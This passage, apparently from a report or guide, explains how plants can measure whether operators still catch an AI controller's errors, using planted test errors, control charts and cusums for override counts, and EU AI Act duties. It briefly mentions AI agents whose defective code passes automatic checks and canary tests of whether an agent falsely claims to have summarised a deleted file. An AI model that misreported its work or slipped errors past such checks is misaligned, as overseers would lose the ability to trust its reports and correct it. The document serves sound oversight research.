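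*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether this hit rate reflects skill at finding real weapons. It compared screeners' results on fake images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. The data covered 1.2 million fake images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who found more fake items also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the hit rate raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fake ones. Planted errors in industrial control should likewise show which crew is better or whether a crew is getting worse, but they will probably overstate the share of real errors that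 operators catch.

Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and 34% were judged unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share judged unrealistic was 65% when the fake item lay among loose objects in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. In the gas unit, a planted proposal to shut off all the steam would be similarly unrealistic.

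Buser and colleagues also calculated how many images it takes to compare screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, which took 159 images. By the last half-year, even 0.7 took 189 images, because most screeners scored near the maximum and their scores differed little. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Operators who talk to each other at handover could learn a small stock of planted errors much faster.

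### People miss more when errors are rare

The more often a plant tests its operators with planted errors, the less the tests resemble normal work, in which errors are rare. People tend to miss rare targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. Eye tracking suggests that this is partly because people look at fewer objects before they give up (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*).

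Experts doing their real jobs seem to be affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. The images had fictitious names and histories, and the system revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

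The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, although the researchers point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. These percentages won't transfer to a plant, because judging a steam proposal is different from searching an image. But they show how misleading a concentrated test could be. If operators caught 88% of errors in a test session but only 70% during normal shifts, the plant would expect them to miss 2.4 of the AI's 20 monthly errors, when they would actually miss 6.

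For one crew in the gas unit, with its 250 genuine proposals a month, the trade-off looks like this:

| Planted errors a month | Share of proposals that are wrong | Time to reach 33 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – |
| 2 | 2.8% | 16.5 months |
| 5 | 3.9% | 6.6 months |
| 10 | 5.8% | 3.3 months |
| 33 | 13% | 1 month |

Evans and colleagues planted cases at a low rate, raising the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. At that rate, each radiologist saw only about eight planted cases, which is enough to estimate the miss rate of the whole group but not of any one person. Similarly, two planted errors per crew per month would give the gas unit 96 tests in a year, but only 24 for each crew.

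### Do tests make operators more careful?

If testing improves vigilance, that is a benefit as well as a source of bias. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen, and mixed extra cases with a known target in among the real ones. Detection of the real targets improved in all four experiments. In one, students found 69% of them without the extra cases and 74% with them. Becker and colleagues also cite research that found better detection at airports that had adopted fake images than at airports that had not.

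When students searched for two letters and all the planted cases contained the same one, they got better at finding only that letter. Operators at a gas plant that planted only bad steam proposals might likewise get better at catching those but not at catching a bad change to the amine flow. The plant should vary the planted errors and report the catch rate for each type.

Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared two people searching independently with one person who also received many planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, the planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms. People became more willing to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at recognising one. In the gas unit, this would mean that operators rejected more correct proposals,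 which might be worthwhile if the incorrect ones were dangerous. Because Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a second searcher, their results don't show that planting is useless for someone who works alone.

Any extra care may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, and in others the checks visibly failed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a plant should insert errors at random intervals and check whether operators catch more of them soon after a previous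 test.

The choice of error mattered even more. Participants fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another, so a plant could get almost any catch rate by choosing easy or hard errors. Participants' ratings of their own performance could not replace testing, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect.

If tests keep operators alert, the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue. A plant that tests its crews for three months, measures a 90% catch rate and then stops testing can't keep using that figure in its safety case.

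### What operators come to expect

Operators will know that the plant runs tests, and this could change how they treat real problems. Someone who assumes that a strange proposal is a test might reject it without reporting the real fault behind it, such as a stuck analyser. Operators might also trust a bad proposal if a message tells them it was not a test, so the screen should announce only the tests. Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners who see weapons only as fake images may similarly assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system inserted no image. They therefore recommend continuing covert tests with real items.

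Planted errors also make the AI look less reliable than it is. With ten planted errors a month, a crew sees 15 wrong proposals among 260, so the odds that a proposal is right fall from 49 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Operators should then need only a third as much evidence to override, according to the earlier formula for the best threshold. That would be a sensible response to what they see, but they would reject more correct proposals. The plant can check for this by comparing the false-rejection rate on genuine proposals before and after the tests begin.

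One reason to plant errors only in AI proposals, and never fake a measurement, alarm or trip on a live plant, is that operators might stop trusting the rest of the screen, which would be much worse than losing trust in the proposals. Another is that the correct response to a fake fault can cause real harm. An operator who sees a false high-pressure alarm may follow the procedure and shut down a healthy unit.

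Even a harmless planted proposal takes up the operator's attention. If an operator has ten minutes to deal with a real anomaly and spends the first two and a half on a planted proposal, a quarter of the time is gone. The software should therefore withdraw the test as soon as any new alarm sounds.

### Canaries and forced reviews for AI agents

In 2026, several researchers proposed similar tests for people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues, who described approval fatigue, suggest planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's output. A company could respond to a missed canary by giving the person a break, moving them to another task or retraining them. They also suggest canaries for the agent, such as asking it to summarise a deleted file to see whether it admits that it can't. They cite the airport studies but report no trial of their own.

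Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine whose AI sorts cybersecurity alerts and handles more of them alone when the crew is busy. Because this could teach the crew to approve whatever the AI passes on, they propose that the system still periodically make someone review a sample of cases. They name industrial control as another possible use. This too is only a design, and they call its central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

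A forced review keeps operators in practice, but it can't measure their catch rate by itself because, as with judge-first sampling, few cases will be wrong and nobody knows in advance which ones. A plant could add planted errors to the sample, but operators who know they are reviewing a sample will probably be more careful than usual.

Planted errors have worked in experiments with AI agents, both in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues and in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. Both experiments took place in single sessions on software tasks, so they don't show how people would react to planted errors after a year of encountering them in their own jobs.

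### Live tests, simulator drills and replays

A plant can also test operators away from the live process, either with drills in a simulator or by having them judge stored situations from the past:

| | Live test | Simulator drill | Replay of past events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Normal shift and normal attention, but only errors that are safe to plant | Serious faults from first sign to recovery, but operators expect trouble | Real data and real AI errors, but no consequences and little time pressure |
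| Risk to the process | Small, if the cancelling works | None | None |
| Main costs | Software to insert and cancel proposals, and an engineer on watch | A simulator, a trainer and crew time | Engineers' time to establish the right answers, and crew time |

At 15 minutes each, 33 simulator drills would take a crew just over eight hours, which a plant could spread over a year of training days. Of these methods, only drills can test what operators do after they notice a dangerous fault. For example, the simulator can freeze the hydrogen sulphide analyser's reading, let the AI cut the steam, and time how long the crew takes to restore the steam.

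The rarity of errors causes the most trouble in replays. The radiologists' laboratory session was in effect a replay, and it made them look much better than they were in the clinic. Mixing errors in at their natural rate of 2% would avoid this, but the crew would have to judge 1,650 cases to meet 33 errors. At a minute each, that is more than 27 hours. The archive may also hold too few suitable errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study of 220 patients deliberately weighted towards cancer, the AI missed only 8 of 95 cancers. Replays are most useful soon after the AI makes a new kind of mistake, when plant staff want to know whether the other crews would have caught it.

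A plant that uses both live tests and drills should include at least one instance of the same harmless error in both. If operators catch 95% of the bad steam proposals in the simulator but only 80% on shift, the plant can roughly estimate how much its drills overstate vigilance, including for faults too dangerous to test live.

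## Telling a real change from chance

Operators in the gas-treatment unit override about 20 of the AI's 1,000 proposals in a normal month. If the count drops to about 12, the operators may have become less careful, the AI may have made fewer proposals worth rejecting, or the drop may be chance. A plant can test some of these explanations with simple arithmetic before questioning the crews.

### What counts as normal

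A baseline is the plant's record of its own normal figures, which it compares with each new month. A single overall rate makes a poor baseline, because operators override some kinds of proposals far more often than others. Suppose they reject 1% of proposals while the unit runs steadily and 11% during start-ups and upsets:

| | Normal month | Calm month |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals in steady running | 900 | 980 |
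| Overrides of these (1%) | 9 | 9.8 |
| Proposals in start-ups and upsets | 100 | 20 |
| Overrides of these (11%) | 11 | 2.2 |
| All overrides | 20 | 12 |

Overrides fall by 40% in the calm month, although operators judge each kind of proposal as before. Pooled figures can also hide a real change. If operators rejected 0.5% of proposals in steady running, but start-ups and upsets produced 150 of the 1,000 proposals, the total would be about 21 overrides and nobody would notice the change.

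The plant can avoid both mistakes by working out how many overrides to expect from the month's actual mix:

expected overrides = sum over all groups of (proposals this month × the group's baseline override rate)

For the calm month this gives 12, so 12 actual overrides are no reason for concern. The groups can combine proposal type, plant state, shift and AI model version, but they quickly become too small. Four crews, five proposal types and three plant states make 60 groups, so 240 overrides a year would average four per group. It is better to start with the two or three factors that make the most difference.

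Alarm floods should be grouped separately because they change which decisions reach the operator. In the submarine design by Conklin and colleagues, the software shows a busy crew fewer low-value alerts, so overrides in busy periods would fall even if the crew's judgement stayed the same. Conklin and colleagues estimate how busy the crew is from data such as the boat's depth and the number of vessels nearby, and they leave manual overrides out of the estimate. A plant should also leave overrides out when it defines its own states. If a high number of overrides helped to classify an hour as "upset", the baseline for upset hours would rise along with the overrides and hide a real increase.

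A model update can have a similar effect. If the new version withholds proposals it is unsure about, operators no longer see the ones they used to reject most often, and their rejection rate falls even if they are just as careful. The plant therefore needs a new baseline after each update, but it should also keep the old one, because a crew that became slightly less careful with every version would always look normal against the latest baseline.

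Early figures may not last, even without a software update. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul through 2.7 million drug alerts. The share of alerts that doctors overrode rose more steeply after about a year, although the software had hardly changed. On average, it was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the increase for the middle half of doctors ranged from 1.5 to 9.3 points. It rose more among trainees than among professors, and more among doctors who received many alerts. The researchers did not assess whether the overrides were right, so the rise could reflect fatigue or familiarity with alerts that seldom mattered.

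The number of proposals also needs a baseline. In the Mayo Clinic study by Al Wahsh and colleagues, overrides rose sharply for three of the most overridden alerts and were stable for eight others. Staff overrode about 95% of the alerts in both groups, so the override rate alone would not have shown the difference.

### A monthly control chart

A control chart plots each month's count between two limits that chance alone rarely crosses. ISU and Analytics Iowa LLC's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015), a set of lecture slides on quality control, gives the usual limits for counts:

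limits = mean ± 3 × √mean

The formula assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of the count is the square root of its mean. For a mean of 20 overrides a month, it is about 4.5, so the limits are 6.6 and 33.4, and only a count below 7 or above 33 raises an alarm. If the underlying rate doesn't change, a false alarm occurs about once in 28 years.

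The drawback is that a fall to 12 raises no alarm. Even if the average stayed at 12 permanently, each month would have less than a 5% chance of falling below 7 and triggering one, so the first alarm would take about 22 months on average.

The chart is worse for a single crew. With a mean of 5 overrides a month, the lower limit is 5 − 6.7, which is below zero, so a crew could stop overriding the AI altogether and never trigger an alarm.

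The limits also have to change with the number of proposals. In a month with a two-week shutdown and only 500 proposals, the plant should expect about 10 overrides, with limits of 0.5 and 19.5.

Overrides aren't always independent, but counting repeated rejections caused by one fault as a single case removes most of the dependence. If the standard deviation of the monthly counts in the baseline is still much larger than the square root of their mean, the plant should widen the limits.

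### Adding up small shortfalls

A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, detects a modest fall much sooner because it adds up the evidence from several months. Engineers use it to look for changes in an AI's input data, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024). Because overrides are counts, they suit a version of the chart designed for counts, which the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* attributes to Lucas (1985).

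The plant first decides what size of fall it wants to detect quickly, here from 20 to 12. It then calculates a reference value between the two:

reference value = (20 − 12) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 12) = 8 ÷ 0.511 ≈ 15.7

Lucas recommended rounding this to a whole number, in this case 16, so that staff can do the sums in their heads. Each month they subtract the number of overrides from 16 and add the result to a running total. If the total drops below zero, they reset it to zero:

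new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 16 − overrides this month)

A normal month with 20 overrides pulls the total down by 4, and a month with 12 pushes it up by 4. The plant investigates when the total reaches a threshold, here 10. In this example the average falls to 12 in May:

| Month | Overrides | 16 − overrides | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 21 | −5 | 0 |
| February | 18 | −2 | 0 |
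| March | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| April | 23 | −7 | 0 |
| May | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| June | 11 | +5 | 8 |
| July | 12 | +4 | 12 (warning) |

Every count is well inside the limits of the monthly chart, but the cusum gives a warning in July. It also shows roughly when the change began, because the total was last at zero in April. The low count in March no longer affected the total after a normal count in April.

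On average, this chart takes about three months to detect a fall to 12 overrides, compared with 22 months for the monthly chart. A smaller fall takes longer to detect, about a year on average if overrides drop only to 16. If nothing has changed, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 30 years. These figures assume Poisson counts and a baseline of exactly 20. A plant can calculate its own figures with free software such as the function Knoth describes in *pois.cusum.arl*.

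A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. With a threshold of 5, the average delay falls to just under two months, and a false alarm occurs about once every three years. The plant could use both thresholds. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* suggests graded alerts in which yellow means paying closer attention, orange means investigating and red means responding immediately. In the gas unit, an engineer might read through the month's overrides when the total reaches 5 and start a formal review at 10.

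A cusum also works for a single crew, though slowly. To detect a fall from 5 overrides a month to 3, it needs a reference value of about 4. With a threshold of 8, it takes about eight months on average to detect the fall and gives a false alarm about once every 17 years. If the crew stopped overriding the AI completely, the total would rise by 4 a month and reach the threshold in two months.

False alarms add up across charts. If the plant ran 20 charts that each gave a false alarm once in 30 years, it would get one about every year and a half. That's manageable if a warning leads to a review, but not if it leads straight to disciplinary action.

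Response times need a slightly different chart because they are measurements, not counts. As with the time-reliability curve, it is best to use their logarithms. For each anomaly, the plant calculates how many standard deviations the logarithm of the response time is above its usual average. It then subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. According to a table from the software company SAS, a chart like this with a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm once in 335 responses on average and detects a rise of three-quarters of a standard deviation after about 13.

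With the median of 4 minutes and σ of 0.6 from the earlier example, that is a rise in the median to about 6.3 minutes. Thirteen anomalies may take a long time to collect, so simulator drills can help. This chart follows the typical response and may miss a case where only the slowest responses get slower, so the plant needs a second chart for the spread.

### What a fall in overrides means

Once the plant knows that the fall is real, it still has to find out why it happened. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether people disagree with an AI agent less over time, which they say would suggest "growing acquiescence rather than improving agent quality". They offer no data that separate the two, and an override count can't do so either. Suppose operators used to stop 10 of the AI's 20 wrong proposals and reject 10 correct ones. Three quite different changes could each reduce the 20 overrides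 to 12:

| | Wrong proposals | Of these, stopped | Correct proposals rejected | Overrides | Wrong actions reaching the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| The AI improves | 4 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Operators get better information | 20 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Operators check less | 20 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The plant becomes safer in two of these cases and more dangerous in the third. In Anthropic's coding experiment, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many approvals, so people do sometimes become more acquiescent. But Anthropic's own staff also intervened less while the agent's success rate doubled. A fall in overrides is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't show that operators have started to over-rely on the AI.

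This is also why a plant can't simply compare its override rate with a safe one. There doesn't seem to be a published rate that is safe everywhere, and it's hard to see how there could be, because the right rate depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its mistakes would be. Crews A and B had the same override rate but very different catch rates. Normal rates can also vary widely. In hospitals, clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, often with good reason, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

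### Reading the measures together

A second measure can rule out some explanations for the first. The table lists patterns that a plant might see after it has allowed for chance and for the mix of proposals:

| Pattern | Possible failure of oversight | Other explanations | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall and approvals get faster | Operators have stopped checking | The AI makes fewer errors, or a new screen makes checking quicker | Planted errors, and a review of accepted proposals |
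| Overrides rise after an update | Operators reject good proposals because they look unfamiliar | The new version is worse, or it makes more proposals in difficult conditions | Run old and new versions on the same past data, and review the overrides |
| Overrides are steady but latency grows | Operators are overloaded or have lost their feel for the process | Anomalies are harder to diagnose, or the AI flags them later | Separate the AI's delay from the operator's, then repeat one fault in the simulator |
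| One crew differs from the rest | The crew checks too little, or rejects too much | It handles more start-ups, or it is the only crew that checks properly | Compare it with the expected count for its mix, then give all crews the same cases |
| Overrides no longer vary with the AI's stated confidence | Operators ignore the confidence figure | The figure no longer predicts errors, or the screen stopped showing it | Compare the AI's error rates at high and low confidence |

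Fewer overrides and faster approvals together are the most worrying combination, but an improved AI could also produce it, because operators spend less time on proposals that are obviously fine. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people still take longer over more complex actions and still ask for more information when the stakes are higher. If operators in the gas unit now approve a large cut in steam as quickly as a tiny one, and no longer open the laboratory results first, an improved AI is a much less likely explanation.

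A rise in overrides after an update may be a good sign, because operators should reject more proposals if the new version makes more mistakes. If reviewers find that most of the new overrides were wrong, operators may need to know what has changed. If most were right, engineers should consider restoring the old version.

Differences between crews are easy to over-interpret. A crew that averages 5 overrides a month will, by chance alone, make one or none in about 4% of months. With four such crews, at least one will have a count that low in about one month in seven. A manager who called in the lowest crew every month would often be reacting to random variation.

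For the confidence pattern, suppose the AI reports low confidence in 200 of its 1,000 proposals. Operators used to reject 14 of these and 6 of the other 800. Now they reject 4 of the 200 and 16 of the 800, which is 2% of each group. The total is still 20, so neither the monthly chart nor the cusum would change.

If the AI is wrong in 6% of the low-confidence proposals and 1% of the others, the confidence figure is useful and operators are ignoring it. If the AI is wrong in 2% of both, the figure no longer helps identify wrong proposals, so operators are right to ignore it and the problem is in the model.

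### What to do after a warning

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a monitoring mode, where people watch for breaches of warning thresholds, from a response mode. Responses range from isolating individual cases or overriding the AI to moving the process to a safe state or shutting the control system down. He also argues that someone who takes part in every decision is part of the control system and can't oversee it independently. In a plant, this means someone outside the shift crew should watch the charts. His framework draws on theory and on interviews with ten managers, mostly in service industries, so it describes the options but doesn't show which work best.

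The plant should review cases first, because the right remedy depends on the cause. An engineer can read the month's overrides, a sample of accepted proposals and the operators' reasons in a day or two. The engineer should also check that the log is complete. If the proposals could cause serious harm, the plant shouldn't wait for the review. It can require the operator's approval for that type of proposal and leave the AI's other work alone. Gaube and colleagues give a similar example from hospitals, where a committee limits an AI to certain groups of patients or a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions.

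If operators miss errors because the evidence is hard to find, the plant should fix the display. Adding explanations may not help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people accept the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that helps explain such results, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Putting the latest laboratory result next to the steam proposal would make checking easy, but a paragraph about the model's reasoning probably wouldn't.

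A plant could also have operators make their own judgment first, which can reduce over-reliance, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike such systems. The plant could require this only for the types of proposal where operators have been missing errors.

Retraining makes sense if operators don't know what a stuck analyser looks like, but it is a weaker remedy if they know and have stopped looking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a potential remedy. It also says that the size and persistence of over-reliance seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a course that worked elsewhere may not work in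 the gas unit.

The evidence is mixed on whether busy people rely on AI more. Some experiments have found that they do, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, also cites research in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Before hiring another operator, the plant can check whether its crews miss more errors on busy shifts than on quiet ones. Removing useless alarms and proposals is worthwhile in any case. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can lead clinicians to override by habit and dismiss the alerts that matter too.

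Lowering the AI's authority limits the damage from a missed error, but it can also add work. If an AI that used to control the steam directly must now ask before every change, operators face hundreds of extra approvals and may soon grant them without checking. It works better to require approval only for the few changes that matter and to narrow the range in which the AI can make the others on its own.

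Returning to manual control removes the AI's errors and is the right choice if staff can trust neither the AI nor the checks on it. But the people who take over may be out of practice, and slow manual control can make matters worse, as it did at the air separation plant. Except in an emergency, the plant should make the change during a quiet period, with extra staff. Crews should also practise manual control regularly so that it remains a safe option.

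After any of these changes, the plant has to check whether it worked, and a quick recovery can be misleading. If a manager retrains a crew because it made only one override last month, the crew will probably make about five next month even if the training did nothing, because one was unusually low. The plant can instead change the screen or the training for two crews first and compare them with the other two. If it is too dangerous to make any crew wait, the plant can restart the cusum at half the threshold, which the textbook chapter calls a head start. If the review had shown that operators were missing errors and overrides still averaged 12 after the fix, the chart for the whole unit would give a new warning after about two months instead of three.

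## Legal duties and the effects of measuring operators

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, but it doesn't require anyone to measure override rates, response times or catch rates. A plant that measures them must comply with data protection and employment law, as well as a ban on AI that infers workers' emotions. It also has to be careful how it uses the results, because operators who know what their managers measure may change their behaviour to improve the figures.

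### What the AI Act requires

The Act's main duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the AI, and others on the deployer, which uses it (here, the company that owns the plant).

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the AI to understand its limitations, monitor it, detect anomalies, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the AI, particularly when it gives recommendations. Awareness is a weak standard, since an operator can know about over-reliance and still accept the steam cut at 03:12 without looking at the laboratory result.

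The Act requires the provider to state the AI's accuracy in the instructions for use, but no article requires a similar figure for the share of errors that people catch.

Under Article 26, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the AI, monitor how it runs, report risks and incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. The full wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, limits the logging duty to logs that the AI system generates automatically and that the deployer controls. If operators type accepted values into the control system by hand, the record of what they did may be in a different log, which the article doesn't cover.

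Six months is also a short time for measuring oversight. A crew in the gas-treatment unit would need slightly longer than that to see the 33 wrong proposals needed to tell a good crew from a mediocre one.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the AI's performance throughout its lifetime after the sale, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so a provider would have good reason to ask plants how many errors their operators catch. However, the only interaction the article mentions is with other AI systems, not with operators. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, and could recommend measures of operator behaviour there.

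Salgado-Criado notes that the Act sets no precise values for the quantities that overseers monitor, and he doubts that general standards will set them. Crew B, which catches a quarter of the AI's errors, would therefore breach no numerical limit. But a company that knew this figure and did nothing would find it hard to argue that its oversight was effective.

### Dates and affected plants

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed most of these duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates that matter to a plant are now:

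| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Similar requirements for AI in machinery, under separate machinery rules | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

Article 72's monitoring duty isn't in the postponed part of the Act, but the rules that define high-risk systems are, so in practice the duty should start when those rules do. An AI system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, but a system meant for public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030. An AI system that a private grid company installs in early 2027 could therefore run for years without any of these duties applying.

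An ordinary chemical plant may not be covered, because the Act's list of critical infrastructure includes digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemicals or oil refining. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow the category further. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists three conditions. The AI must be a safety component, it must help to run one of these services, and the company that uses it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

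The gas-treatment unit's AI may or may not be high-risk, even if the unit's owner has that status. It saves steam, and the 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation. But under the same amendments, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a wrong steam cut can leave poisonous hydrogen sulphide in the gas. The classification would probably depend largely on whether an independent trip would stop that gas before it reached anyone. In draft examples from the European Commission, a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines isn't high-risk, partly because separate safety systems keep working without it.

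The draft examples also treat the presence of a human decision-maker as a reason for a lower classification. One describes a system that warns a grid control room of impending outages. The Commission would not class it as high-risk, because it doesn't act by itself, it is only one precaution among several and a false warning causes no outage. That reasoning is fair for false warnings, but a missed warning could still do harm if operators had come to rely on the AI and stopped checking for problems themselves. Article 14 singles out systems that give recommendations as especially likely to cause over-reliance, yet under the draft many of these systems would not have to comply with that article.

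A chemical plant's AI could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an outside assessment. The amendments moved machinery out of this group. The Commission now has to add similar requirements for providers to the machinery rules, covering oversight, logs and monitoring after sale. It doesn't have to reflect Article 26, so the deployer's duties don't carry over.

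Software that assesses operators could be high-risk even in a plant whose control AI isn't, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. A spreadsheet that counts overrides wouldn't be covered, since it isn't AI, but the formaldehyde study's model for predicting which participants would fail probably would be if a company used it on its staff.

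### What acceptance figures tell a regulator

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to recommending these measurements. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it proposes regular external audits of how much people accept automated decisions without questioning them. The paper is not a legal interpretation, and the EDPS has no authority over refineries.

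The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgement, not as proof that they weren't. It is right to be cautious, because even perfect operators in the gas-treatment unit would accept 98% of the AI's proposals.

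A high acceptance rate may also mean that people aren't free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they were overworked and poorly trained and had no clear rules on when to override it. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Counting overrides at those offices would have revealed little about the advisers' judgement.

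The EDPS also presents a proposal by the researcher Laux that organisations publish the results of testing their human oversight. Nothing in the AI Act requires this. The NRC reviews how US nuclear plants monitor human performance, but that practice predates AI agents.

### Limits on measuring operators

An override log is personal data even if it shows only a workstation and a time, because the shift roster reveals who was there. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a plant needs a legal basis and a stated purpose for collecting this data, and may collect only what that purpose requires. The plant usually can't rely on consent, since employees aren't really free to refuse their employer. A plant that collects response times to improve its alarms can't simply reuse them later to decide bonuses.

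The plant also has to delete personal data it no longer needs, which conflicts with keeping a baseline that covers several years. It could keep monthly totals for each crew and delete the individual entries once reviewers have finished with them, but then nobody could recheck an old case.

Before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer has to inform the affected workers and their representatives. National law can go further. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in introducing technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Planted errors need particular care because they only work if operators don't know when one is coming. An employer can still tell everyone that tests take place, what they are for and who sees the results.

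Measurements of the body face stricter limits. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the AI Act prohibits emotion recognition systems in the workplace, except for medical and safety reasons. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly and doesn't accept it as a basis for general monitoring of stress. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, however. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines also place purely physical states such as pain or fatigue outside the high-risk biometric uses, which include emotion recognition.

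Applied to the measures in the control-room experiments, the rules look roughly like this:

| Measure | Emotion ban | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Displays opened, response times | Not affected | Personal data |
| Where the operator looked | Not affected, unless software infers a feeling from it | Personal data, and intrusive |
| Pulse or eyelid movement, to detect fatigue | Probably not affected | Often health data, which needs a special legal ground |
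| Pulse or facial expression, to detect stress or frustration | Probably banned without a specific safety reason | Often health data |

An AI that detects an operator falling asleep is therefore much easier to justify than one that scores the operator's frustration. Pulse and sweating are hard to classify because the same signal could reflect fatigue, fear or a warm room. They also gave conflicting results in the experiments, so a plant that used them on real shifts would take a legal risk for a measure of doubtful value.

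### Turning measures into targets

Even when a plant collects its data lawfully, it can spoil them by rewarding operators for their measured results. Suppose a manager decides that overrides are a sign of distrust and limits them to 1% of proposals. Crew A, which used to stop 18 of the AI's 20 errors, may now override only 10 of the 1,000 proposals. Even if all 10 overrides stop real errors, 10 wrong actions reach the plant instead of 2.

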